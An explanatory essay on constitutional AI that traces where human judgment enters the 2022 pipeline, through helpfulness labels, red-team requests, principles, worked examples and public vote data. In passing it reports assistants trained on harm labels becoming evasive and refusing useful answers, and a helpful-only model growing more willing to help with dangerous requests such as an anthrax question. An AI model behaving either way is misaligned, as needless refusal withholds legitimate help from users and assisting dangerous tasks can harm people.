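# How much human judgment is in AI feedback: helpful-only starting models and pretraining text in constitutional AI

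## What was claimed, and what counts as human feedback

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful answers. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in December 2022 and uses it to train its Claude models. A developer writes a short list of principles in ordinary English, and an AI model applies them to decide which of two answers is less harmful, a job that paid human raters used to do. The developer then trains an assistant on these decisions. In the abstract of *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described the result as a harmless assistant trained "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". Their next sentence makes a broader claim: "The only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles".

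A human label here is a judgment that a developer collects from a person to use in training. It usually records which of two responses the person thought was better.

### Two readings of the claim

The abstract can be read narrowly to mean that nobody labelled outputs as harmful or harmless for the new assistant's training. It can also be read broadly to mean that the method needs no human labels at all, and that people contributed only a page of principles. The phrase about "harmful outputs" supports only the narrow reading, though the sentence about oversight, taken alone, suggests the broad one.

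Many later summaries suggest that the method's only human input is its written principles. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), an attempt to replicate the method on the much smaller Llama 3-8B, presents it as needing about ten human-written principles where older methods needed thousands of human labels. A survey of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), describes human feedback as entering only through the writing of the principles. In the legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the AI replaces human feedback with its own, based on a constitution that people wrote. In one paragraph of Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*, the reporter writes that "the human in the loop has been replaced by an AI", then quotes Anthropic as saying only that the model "received no human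 data on harmlessness".

The broad reading is wrong about the original experiment. In the paper's discussion section, Bai and colleagues wrote that they "still relied on human supervision in the form of helpfulness labels". They began with a helpful-only model, an assistant trained with human labels to be helpful but not trained to refuse or avoid harm. Later they mixed 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness into the same training data as the AI's comparisons about harm. They thought a developer could probably do without the helpfulness labels too, by prompting a pretrained model extensively, but they left that to future work. Their stated goal was to make human supervision "more efficient, transparent, and targeted", not to remove it.

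Other descriptions also present the replacement of human feedback as partial. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, an April 2023 policy memo, describes the method as "partly" replacing training on human feedback. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, correctly describes the starting point as a model trained on human feedback about helpfulness, and limits the replacement to labels about harm.

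The narrow claim is still substantial, because crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants preferred the constitutional one to assistants trained on human harm labels. But if nobody told the AI which answers were harmful, and the principles fill about a page, the claim doesn't explain where the AI got its idea of harm. People may have contributed a good deal to it.

### How a model comes to judge answers

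In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous corpus, most of it written by people. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training is all the later training that shapes it into an assistant.

Suppose a user asks for help in hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Answer A recommends an app that will do the job. Answer B calls this an invasion of the neighbour's privacy and advises against it. (The example is from Bai and colleagues, who use the two answers as the draft and the revision of one reply.)

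The standard method of post-training in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A crowdworker reads the two answers and picks one, say B. That pick is one human label. The developer collects many more, typically tens of thousands, and uses them to train a preference model, which many papers call a reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a score, *r*. A common way of linking scores to choices is

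P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that a person prefers answer B is one half if both answers have equal scores, and about 88% if B's score is higher by 2. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become likely. The assistant then generates responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The preference model has learned to score those practice responses in place of crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues point out that RLHF had therefore already moved some way towards supervision by AI. Constitutional AI brings in AI one step earlier. For comparisons about harm, an AI judge (the "feedback model" in the 2022 paper) replaces the crowdworker, and a preference model then learns from the judge's choices.

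The judge, a language model, answers a multiple-choice question. The developer gives it the conversation, one principle from the constitution, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can take the probabilities of the two letters and rescale them to add up to one. If the model gives 0.05 to (A) and 0.45 to (B), the label is 10% for A and 90% for B. Such labels are AI feedback, and training on them is called RLAIF. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many current judges write out their reasoning before they choose.

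The method has spread in large part because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent. Even so, Lambert thinks that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, and that leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Three kinds of human input

People can influence the judge's choice between A and B in quite different ways, and much of the confusion about "human feedback" comes from failing to distinguish them.

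Human judgment enters AI feedback most obviously through labels collected for training. Each label is one person's answer to a particular question, and the instructions that person was given affect it. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers were simply asked which response was more harmless. Bai and colleagues think this probably produced a lot of data favouring evasive replies, since "I can't answer that" harms nobody, and the models trained on that data did become evasive. Labels can also affect a judge indirectly. A developer may collect them for one purpose and then turn the resulting model into a judge for another, or train a judge on the outputs of somebody else's model that learned from human labels. Recycled human feedback is the part of a judge's verdicts that depends on human labels collected earlier to train the same model or a different one.

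People also write text to steer the model, most plainly in the constitution. In 2022 it included 16 principles for comparing responses, and the developers drew one at random for each comparison. These principles differ from labels because they don't record a judgment about any particular pair of answers. By January 2026 the constitution had become much longer and more discursive. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the document explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them.

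Worked examples are harder to classify. Bai and colleagues put a few before each question to the judge, each with a prompt and a pair of responses written beforehand. Whoever writes such an example and marks the right choice has judged a case much as a crowdworker would. But there are only a handful of examples, and they are part of the text the judge reads and do not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They seem best counted as steering text, though they are label-like. The prompts belong here as well, since crowdworkers wrote many of the questions meant to bait the assistant into bad behaviour and so influenced which cases the judge saw.

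The remaining category is inherited judgment, the evaluative patterns that a model absorbs from human text that nobody wrote as training labels. The principles rely heavily on it. Under one principle, the model acting as judge picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Under another, it picks the response that sounds more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. That principle doesn't describe what either man thought, so the judge has to supply that knowledge. Bai and colleagues remarked on how few bits of information the principles contain.

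Anthropic now takes this into account when it writes for its models. It explains in *Claude's Constitution* that it uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because Claude learned from so much human writing that it will probably think in human concepts unless something steers it elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers the same dependence in terms of measurement. An economist can trace the preferences in a model trained on human labels back to a sample of people, whereas preferences learned from AI labels trace back to the labelling model, which may mean the text it was trained on.

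Crowdworkers also compared the finished assistants in 2022, but developers used these comparisons to evaluate the models rather than train them. The comparisons count as human input here only where developers changed the training in response.

### The removal test

A list of inputs does not show how much any of them matters. For that there is a simple test: an input matters to the extent that the judge's verdicts would change if a developer removed it or replaced it with something else. Take a large set of answer pairs. Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives to answer B in a pair, and *p*₋ᵢ the probability that it would give without input *i*. The effect of the input is then the average size of the change,

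effect of *i* = average of |p − p₋ᵢ| over all the pairs.

A cruder version counts how often removing the principle flips the preferred answer. In the wifi case, suppose the judge gives B 90% with the principle and 88% without it. The principle then has almost no effect, and the judge's view of wifi theft came from elsewhere. If B fell to 55% without the principle, the principle would account for most of the judge's preference for B.

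Removing a principle can give a different answer from replacing it. Removing one that agrees with what the judge would do anyway has little effect, while replacing it with one that favors the *more* harmful response might reverse every verdict. Both results would be correct, because the first tests whether the judge needed the instruction and the second tests whether it follows instructions.

Some inputs are also much easier to remove than others. Anyone who can run the judge can delete a principle or a worked example. To remove human labels, a developer has to rebuild the judge from a base model that never learned from them. No one can remove pretraining, because without it there is no judge. A researcher can at most train another model on a different or filtered corpus, which is very expensive.

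Overlap between inputs also makes their effects hard to measure separately. Suppose that the pretraining corpus and a set of human labels would each be enough to teach a judge that breaking into a network is wrong. Removing only the labels would not change the verdict, and replacing only the relevant text in the corpus may not change it either. Each input can therefore appear to have no effect when tested alone, even though the verdict depends on having at least one of them. The effects of separate inputs need not add up to 100%, so a statement such as "30% of the judge's feedback is really human" means little until somebody specifies what they removed and what they left in place.

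The test is about the judge's verdicts, but published results often measure something related. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a follow-up study from Anthropic, used only AI feedback to address problematic traits but found that adding human helpfulness data significantly improved performance. This shows that the human labels mattered to the system as a whole, but not whether a single verdict about harm would have been different without them. In the 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles the model used to revise its own answers and saw no significant effect on the revisions' harmlessness scores. This doesn't show that the principles hardly mattered, because the researchers never removed all of them, they scored revised answers rather than verdicts, and the preference model that did the scoring had itself learned from human labels.

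### Human norms and human labels

The claim that a judge uses human norms can be true without the claim that it uses human labels, and vice versa. The claim about norms concerns the standards that show up in the judge's verdicts, while the claim about labels concerns how a developer made the judge. A base model with no post-training might prefer one answer over another because, in the text it learned from, people mostly treat breaking into a neighbour's network as wrong. It would then be applying a human norm without any human labels. A developer could also pay a thousand people to mark which of two answers is longer. A judge trained on those marks would depend entirely on human labels but would have learned no moral norm from them.

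The absence of harm labels therefore does not make a judge independent of human judgment, though the broad reading of the 2022 abstract tends to encourage that conclusion. Agreement between the judge and human raters is also not, by itself, a sign that someone's labels have leaked in, although a sceptic who has just learned about the helpfulness labels could easily think it is.

The difference matters in practice because a developer can look up the instructions behind a set of labels, ask who the raters were, and collect the labels again. When Bai and colleagues decided that their earlier comparisons had rewarded evasion, they could identify the instruction responsible. For their new tests, they told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. No comparable instruction exists for a norm that a model picked up from its pretraining corpus. Bai and colleagues called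 the patterns instilled by pretraining "something of a black box".

Human and AI feedback also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Crowdworkers who misjudge the wifi question will often err in different directions, so with enough of them the mistakes partly cancel. A single AI judge that picked up a slant from its corpus can repeat it in every label.

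## Where human input enters the original constitutional AI pipeline

Bai and colleagues described their 2022 experiment in enough detail to trace most of the human input step by step. This section describes that experiment, which used models of up to 52 billion parameters, not how Anthropic trains Claude today.

The experiment had two stages. In the supervised stage, a helpful-only model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The researchers then trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement stage, an AI judge compared pairs of the new model's answers. A preference model learned from the judge's choices, and the new model then learned to give answers that the preference model scored highly.

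Bai and colleagues described human oversight more exactly in their introduction than in their abstract. They wrote that it came from the principles along with "a small number of examples used for few-shot prompting", which means placing worked examples before a question so that the model picks up the pattern. This description still omits a good deal of human input, including the harmful requests.

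### The harmful requests

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the requests while red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, gave them a short list of possible topics and asked them to get the AI "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They let each worker decide what counted as "harmful" because they considered the concept complex and subjective. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

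The cases therefore depended heavily on what a few dozen crowdworkers thought to ask. Bai and colleagues also added 140,335 requests written by a pretrained model prompted with a few examples. Anthropic's 2023 follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, took such examples from the human-written attacks. If the 2022 team did the same, the generated requests probably extended the crowdworkers' themes more than they added new ones.

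The red-teaming sessions also produced human judgments about harm. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Anthropic used these picks to train its earlier harmless assistants but did not use them as training labels for the constitutional one. However, the red-team prompts were partial conversations, and where one included an earlier AI reply, a person may well have chosen that reply because it was the more harmful of two. These choices influenced what the model had to respond to but not which of its responses were labeled as better, so the narrow claim about harm labels still holds.

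### Critique, revision and a change of model

In the wifi example, the helpful-only model first recommended the hacking app. The researchers then added an instruction, written in advance, to identify ways the reply was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model wrote that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. The researchers next instructed it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advised against hacking. They kept only the user's request and the new reply for training.

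The result has the same form as the original exchange, so the model can repeat the procedure on it. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on every request. In each round they randomly drew one of 16 principles, each a critique instruction paired with a revision instruction. They kept the revisions from all four rounds.

The instruction in the wifi example lists seven kinds of fault, but not invasion of privacy. The word "privacy" doesn't appear in any of the other principles either, including the separate set of 16 for comparing answers, so the model must have got the idea elsewhere. The pretraining corpus is the most likely source, but the model had also learned from human helpfulness labels by then, and one example isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

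The principles did affect the text. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. By the third revision, the reply included a warning that theft is illegal. In its fourth critique, the model wrote that discussing illegality so frankly might be too intense for young children, and it then removed the warning. One of the 16 principles concerns whether a reply is suitable for young children, and the random draw had evidently selected it. The principle changed the reply's tone, but the reply had opposed stealing since the first revision and continued to do so.

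Worked examples were another human contribution. The model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, so the researchers showed it examples of both. In one, a user plans to set fire to a former boss's car and the assistant advises against it. The critique is favorable and the revision repeats the reply word for word, so the model could learn that it may leave a good answer unchanged.

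In another example, a user complains about poor people on welfare, and the assistant responds with a political opinion, that a fair society means helping people in need through welfare and social programs. The critique describes this response as thoughtful and harmless. None of the principles mentions welfare, so a reader who looked for the developers' values only in the constitution would miss this view.

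Bai and colleagues next fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised responses. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected body of text.) They specify this in the method section, but the abstract's wording, "finetune the original model on revised responses", could suggest that they continued training the helpful-only model. Because they started from a pretrained model, its weights had not been trained on human preference labels when this fine-tuning began.

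The helpful-only model generated all of the roughly one million replies used to train the new model. Of these, 731,324 were revisions, four for each of 182,831 harmful requests. To keep the new model helpful, the researchers added 270,592 replies, two for each of 135,296 ordinary requests that crowdworkers had written. The helpful-only model had itself been trained on human labels, each recording which of two answers a crowdworker found more helpful. Those labels could influence the new model only through the generated replies.

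The 2023 follow-up skipped the supervised stage and started reinforcement learning from a partly trained helpful-only model so, unlike in the original experiment, that model's weights carried over into the finished assistant. The statement "Constitutional AI starts from a helpful-only model" is true of both experiments, but in different senses.

### Two judges

For the reinforcement stage, the supervised model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and the judge chose between them under a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues used the judge's rescaled probabilities for the letters A and B as labels. These "soft" labels preserve the judge's degree of confidence, whereas a "hard" label would record only which answer won. Soft labels led to much better results. The researchers suspected that this was because the judge was fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave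 90% were the better ones about nine times in ten.

Bai and colleagues used two different judges, so whether the judge had learned from human feedback depends on the version of the experiment.

In the plain version, the judge was a pretrained language model with no post-training, so it had not been trained on any human preference labels, including labels for helpfulness. Its prompt included the principle and a few worked examples.

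In the other version, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Bai and colleagues used the helpful-only RLHF model for this, which had been trained on human labels, because it typically wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually settled on one answer before the judge chose, so the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and no longer well calibrated. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the labels, raising any below 40% to 40% and lowering any above 60% to 60%.

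The claim that the judge was trained on human feedback therefore applies to the chain-of-thought version but not the plain one. Crowdworkers rated the assistants from both versions as significantly more harmless than those trained with RLHF. The chain-of-thought assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the plain one. The main result evidently didn't require a judge trained on human labels, which counts against the suspicion that the AI's verdicts about harm were simply the helpfulness labels in another form.

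This comparison does not cleanly test that suspicion, because the two versions also differed in question format, written reasoning and clamping. Both judges also chose between answers from the supervised model, which had been trained on the helpful-only model's text. Human labels could therefore still affect which answers were available, even when they played no part in training the judge.

The chain-of-thought judge was also given examples with reasoning written by a person, and these contain explicit human judgments about harm. In one, a user asks about the weakest points of the human body. Both answers list them, and the writer prefers the one with less detail about how to attack them. The writer defines "harmless" here as not giving details on how to attack people. In another example, a user asks about date-rape drugs. The writer calls both answers bad and picks the one that mentions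 that the practice is illegal.

The researchers inserted a randomly drawn principle into each of these examples, but the reasoning and the verdict stayed the same regardless of the principle. One example compares two outlines for an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire and prefers the one that follows the user's request to number the sections. The verdict would be the same whether the principle was about helpfulness or about racism and sexism. The judge probably learned from such examples what a sensible verdict looks like in general, and relatively little about how to apply a given principle. Bai and colleagues did not test this, for instance by running the judge without the examples.

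### The 438-question test

Before training any assistant on AI feedback, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues had written about half of the 438 test questions for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), with around fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category called "other". By late 2022, Anthropic's models could get well over 90% of these earlier questions right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle kinds of harm.

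*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* compares preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that lacked that training. The preference models scored each answer, and the higher score counted as their choice. The language models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form. At 52 billion parameters, the language models performed slightly worse than the preference models. Reasoning before answering improved their results considerably, and averaging over five chains of reasoning improved them slightly more. From the trend, the researchers expected larger models to be competitive.

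The multiple-choice results included pretrained models, so the test is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to recognise harm without preference labels. It is weaker evidence on whether AI can replace crowdworkers, because Anthropic's researchers wrote the questions and decided which answers were correct. Several of the same people worked on constitutional AI, so a high score meant agreement with a small group of colleagues who also had a say in the principles.

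The researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of the roughly 320 ordinary pairs of answers on which Bai, Jones and colleagues compared them. One of the questions from 2021, in which a user asks how American presidential elections work, suggests why. In one answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The other answer is long and confident but contains errors, such as a claim that a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes. The researchers marked the admission of ignorance as better, but a preference model trained on crowdworkers' labels scored the other much higher. Crowdworkers were not expected to do much fact-checking, so it isn't surprising that a model trained to predict their choices got this wrong.

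Some of the harder questions count an evasive answer as wrong, which puts the preference models at a further disadvantage because the crowdworkers' older harm labels had probably taught them to reward evasion. The gap between the AI judges and the preference models might have been wider if crowdworkers had marked the test.

### What the counts show

Once the judge had labelled its comparisons, the researchers mixed them with human ones and trained a single preference model on both. The human share of this mixture is

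135,296 / (135,296 + 182,831) ≈ 42.5%.

That is a large share for a method whose abstract says that the only human oversight is a list of principles. Bai and colleagues themselves described the result as a "hybrid" human/AI preference model. But the percentage depends a great deal on what one chooses to count:

| Material | From people | From models | Human share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests, supervised stage | 42,496 | 140,335 | 23% |
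| Ordinary requests, supervised stage | 135,296 | 0 | 100% |
| Replies used for fine-tuning | 0 | 1,001,916 | 0% |
| Comparisons about harm | 0 | 182,831 | 0% |
| Comparisons about helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 | 100% |
| All comparisons | 135,296 | 182,831 | 42.5% |
| Requests used in reinforcement learning | 177,792 | 1,105,777 | 14% |

People made all of the helpfulness comparisons and none of the harm comparisons, so the 42.5% is an average across both kinds, not the human share of the verdicts on harm. It also doesn't describe the judge, because the human comparisons entered the mixture after the judge had produced its verdicts.

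A count also treats all comparisons as equally influential, which they were not. Let *d* be the difference between the scores that the preference model gives to two answers, and let *q* be the label, the target probability that the first answer is better. Under the usual training rule, the label pulls on the difference with a strength of

|*q* − 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))|.

If the preference model scores both answers equally, the fraction is 0.5. Bai, Jones and colleagues treated each human comparison as certain, so *q* is 1 and the pull is 0.5. A clamped label from the chain-of-thought judge is at most 60%, so its pull is at most 0.1. The pull of a human comparison is therefore at least five times that of an AI one. At a ratio of five, human comparisons would account for about 79% of the total pull, although they made up only 42.5% of the comparisons. This holds only for the clamped version and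 only while the scores are equal, and the two sets of comparisons were about different requests, so they did not compete directly. Still, 79% is as defensible a measure of how human the mixture was as 42.5%.

Both figures leave out some human judgments. The preference models of early 2022 went through an extra round of training before they were trained on crowdworker labels. Askell and colleagues had built this round from public Stack Exchange and Reddit data and from vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reverted. On Stack Exchange, for instance, an answer's popularity can indicate which of two answers people preferred. Bai and colleagues followed the earlier process for training preference models. If they kept this step, large numbers of internet users also contributed to the preference model without knowing it, and no count of labels includes them.

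The share of human comparisons in the preference data can be a poor measure of how much human input matters. In the 2023 follow-up, researchers trained one preference model on 97,706 AI comparisons and no human ones, and called reinforcement learning against it "truly RLAIF". Yet a helpful-only model had written the pairs of answers being compared, and reinforcement learning started from another helpful-only model, so human labels had influenced both the answers and the starting model.

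The researchers then trained a second preference model on the same AI comparisons plus an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness. The assistant trained with the first preference model did well for about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, then became evasive and steadily less helpful, while the assistant trained with the second did not become evasive. Crowdworkers marked down evasive answers, so the first assistant's harmlessness scores eventually fell too. The human labels about helpfulness therefore affected how harmless the assistant seemed to crowdworkers, even though neither preference model was trained on human comparisons about harm.

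### Human judgment in the tests

To rate the finished assistants, Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 model snapshots taken during training. A crowdworker wrote the human side of a conversation and at each turn chose between replies from two models. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means that crowdworkers should prefer the higher-rated model's reply about 64% of the time.

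The constitutional assistants did best on harmlessness, but the comparison with the assistant trained on human harm labels was not quite fair. Red teamers had given those older labels by picking the more harmful of two replies, and the assistant trained on them had learned to evade. Testers in the new comparison had instructions to penalise evasion when two answers were equally harmless. The researchers suspected that this lowered the label-trained assistant's harmlessness score and raised that of the helpful-only assistant, and they noted that the gap between the two was much smaller than in their earlier work. The older labels also came mainly from Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers, while the new tests used Surge AI workers.

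The experiment changed both who judged harm and what the developers wanted from a harmless answer. A fair comparison would have needed new human harm labels collected under the new instruction. Without them, the result shows that AI feedback with up-to-date principles beat human feedback with out-of-date instructions. That is a real advantage of the method, since rewriting a principle takes far less work than collecting tens of thousands of labels again. But it doesn't show that the AI judges harm better than a crowdworker with the same instructions.

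The researchers' own opinions of the outputs also influenced training. They noticed that an assistant trained for too long could become harsh, or could add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests, so they rewrote some of the principles. Three of the 16 principles for comparing answers now include a warning against choosing replies that are, for example, "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They arrived at clamping the labels in a similar way. They tried limits of 20% and 80%, saw a slight improvement, then tried 40% and 60% and kept those. For each of these changes, somebody read or compared outputs and decided which were worse, but nobody recorded those decisions as labels.

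Bai and colleagues also used old harm labels for measurement. They used preference models trained entirely on human feedback to check whether each round of revision made the answers less harmful. They also trained a language model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, using red teamers' ratings of how well they had succeeded in getting a model to say something bad. Bai and colleagues cautioned that different workers might use the scale differently.

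The 2023 researchers used this kind of harmfulness score alongside crowdworkers' comparisons, and the two gave different rankings. The assistant trained without human helpfulness comparisons was the most harmless of three by the predicted score, but it fell behind in the crowdworkers' comparisons once it had become evasive. The researchers attributed the difference to the instruction about evasive answers, which applied to the crowdworkers' comparisons but not to the older ratings the score was based on.

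## What a helpful-only starting model passes on

In the 2022 experiment, the helpful-only model wrote every reply and revision that the constitutional assistant learned to imitate. In the chain-of-thought version, it also acted as the judge. If it had learned what counts as harm from the crowdworkers' helpfulness labels, then the AI's verdicts on harm partly reflected the crowdworkers' judgment.

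### How Anthropic made the model

Bai, Jones and colleagues published the procedure in April 2022, and the constitutional AI team reused it with only the helpfulness data.

The researchers invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the platform's "Masters" qualification, and about 20 of them produced about 80% of the labels. The researchers then worked regularly with a select group of about 30, roughly half of them from the freelancing site Upwork. They looked for good writers, guessing that these would also be good judges, and didn't screen anyone for agreement with other raters. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 19 were white, 20 had a college or graduate degree and none was over 54.

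Each worker asked a model for help with a text-based task and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In its guidance, Anthropic compared good help to what a friend or an expert would give, and warned workers not to reward invented facts or needless chatter. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Anthropic called an exact price a "terrible response", because the model couldn't know it, and preferred a reply that admitted this and gave a rough estimate. Otherwise, the researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant.

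The labels soon affected which replies workers saw. For the first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, there was no RLHF model, so workers compared replies from a language model that imitated a well-behaved assistant. Two researchers had written 14 fictional conversations for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and the team had trained the model to respond as if it had just read them. For the next 52,000 comparisons, a preference model trained on the workers' earlier choices selected the best of several candidate replies, usually 16, before workers saw any. The last 22,000 involved RLHF models that the team retrained about once a week.

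The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference, then trained the preference model on the rest. The assistant in training, called the policy, then wrote replies to about 500,000 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 137,000 of these, and a language model wrote the others after reading about ten human examples. For each reply, the policy received the reward

*r*(total) = *r*(preference model) − λ × *D*.

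*D* measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. But λ was only 0.001 and *D* typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1. When two replies' scores differ by 0.1, the predicted preference for the higher-scoring one is only about 52.5%. Training therefore optimized the policy almost entirely for the preference model's score.

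For the constitutional AI experiment, Bai and colleagues started RLHF directly from a pretrained model, because first training a model to imitate the 14 conversations had added little. Those conversations could still have had some influence, since they affected the replies that the first workers compared.

### Votes and reverted edits

Anthropic's researchers added a round of training on public votes and edits and called it "preference model pretraining." Good human labels are expensive, and several large websites already record what their users approve of.

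On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, users vote on answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. An accepted answer with seven upvotes scores 4, and an unaccepted answer with one upvote scores 1. Two answers to the same question with different scores make one training pair, and the researchers collected 5.8 million such pairs. From Reddit they took 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They took another 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia changes that an editor had undone as suspected vandalism, and labelled the restored text as better.

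That is about 8.3 million pairs, or roughly 70 for every helpfulness comparison that crowdworkers made for the April paper. But a vote is an imprecise judgment. Voters probably reward code that works on a programming question, and on Reddit they may reward a joke. The researchers also chose which parts of Reddit to include. They included forums on philosophy, relationship advice and changing one's mind, but left out AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, because it overlapped with a dataset of moral judgments that they wanted to use as a test.

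The researchers got better results by teaching the model to match labels to answers than by teaching it the rankings directly. If answer A ranked above answer B, the model learned that the label "good" suits A better than "bad" does, and the reverse for B. After 500 pairs of later training, models prepared this way were about five percentage points more accurate than models that had learned the rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the difference was about two points. The researchers attribute it to a model having to unlearn one community's ranking before it can learn another. If they are right, the stage mainly passed on a general readiness to tell better text from worse, and less of what Reddit or Stack Exchange users liked.

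Five of the seven datasets used to test the extra stage were about moral questions, such as whether an action is acceptable. Large preference models that had gone through the stage generally needed fewer labelled examples to do well on these tests. Public votes and edits may therefore have made it easier for a preference model to learn about harm, even though few of them were about harm.

The papers don't make clear whether the constitutional AI preference models went through this stage. Bai and colleagues wrote that they trained theirs "following the process in" the April paper, but they don't mention preference model pretraining by name when describing the method. They probably kept the stage, since they listed changes from the earlier procedure, such as the new starting point for RLHF, and didn't include dropping it.

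If so, votes and edits influenced both the preference model behind the helpful-only assistant and the hybrid one behind the final assistant. They would not have influenced the plain judge in this way, because it was a pretrained language model that had never learned from any preference model. Its pretraining data very likely included pages from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, but as ordinary text.

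### What helpfulness labels can teach

Most obviously, the labels trained the model to follow instructions, such as a request for a critique. Bai and colleagues described their starting point as "any model trained to follow instructions", which suggests they didn't think the particular labels mattered much.

The model may also have learned revision quite directly from the labels. In a Slack message, Bai, Jones and colleagues suggested, among other things, that their select workers ask the model to rewrite a text in another style or turn an angry email full of curse words into a friendly one. Removing the harmful parts of a reply is a similar task.

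Helpfulness training apparently mattered more for getting the largest model to rewrite replies on request than for making it good at critiquing them. When the constitutional AI team skipped the critique and asked for a revision straight away, small models did worse on harmlessness, but large ones did about as well as before. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies.

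Style and a general idea of a good answer are harder to separate. Crowdworkers rewarded replies that were polite, direct and suitably modest, and the new assistant then imitated about a million replies from a model with those habits. Anthropic had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, and the RLHF models did improve on a test of truthfulness, but workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A model trained on such choices learns partly to be honest and partly to look well informed.

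### Whether they also teach harm

The name "helpful-only" is slightly misleading. In its detailed guidance for the helpfulness task, Anthropic said that the AI should never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior, and that if a user asks for something highly inappropriate, "it should politely refuse". Some of the helpfulness labels therefore probably reflect a judgment about harm. A label also reflects such a judgment if the worker rejected a reply for being insulting.

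Three measurements suggest that this had little effect on serious cases. In the April paper, the researchers trained preference models only on helpfulness comparisons and tested them on comparisons about harm. The models scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing because they consistently gave the higher score to the reply that red teamers had marked as more harmful.

In the December paper, the helpful-only model's predicted harmfulness score rose over the course of RLHF, based on 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked red-team prompts. Crowdworkers also rated it less harmless in the later stages. Bai and colleagues thought this was because the model had become more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as answering a question about how to make anthrax.

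The third measurement, which I find the most telling, concerns the revisions.

The researchers scored each round with two preference models, one trained on human harm labels and one on human helpfulness labels. Harmlessness scores rose with every round and helpfulness scores fell, so the helpful-only model was making its replies worse by the standard of the helpfulness labels it had been trained on. When it advised against hacking the neighbour's wifi, it applied a norm that those labels had, on balance, not rewarded.

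These measurements are better evidence of what the helpfulness labels trained the model to do than of what it could recognise. The harm comparisons in the April data tended to favour evasive replies, so a preference model trained on helpfulness may have marked down "I can't answer that" because it was useless, not because the model favoured harm. A score far below chance is also informative, since a model that is right 30% of the time would be right 70% of the time if someone reversed its answers. In principle, helpfulness labels could improve a model's ability to identify dangerous replies while rewarding it for giving them. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to score an answer above a refusal, which requires no concept of harm.

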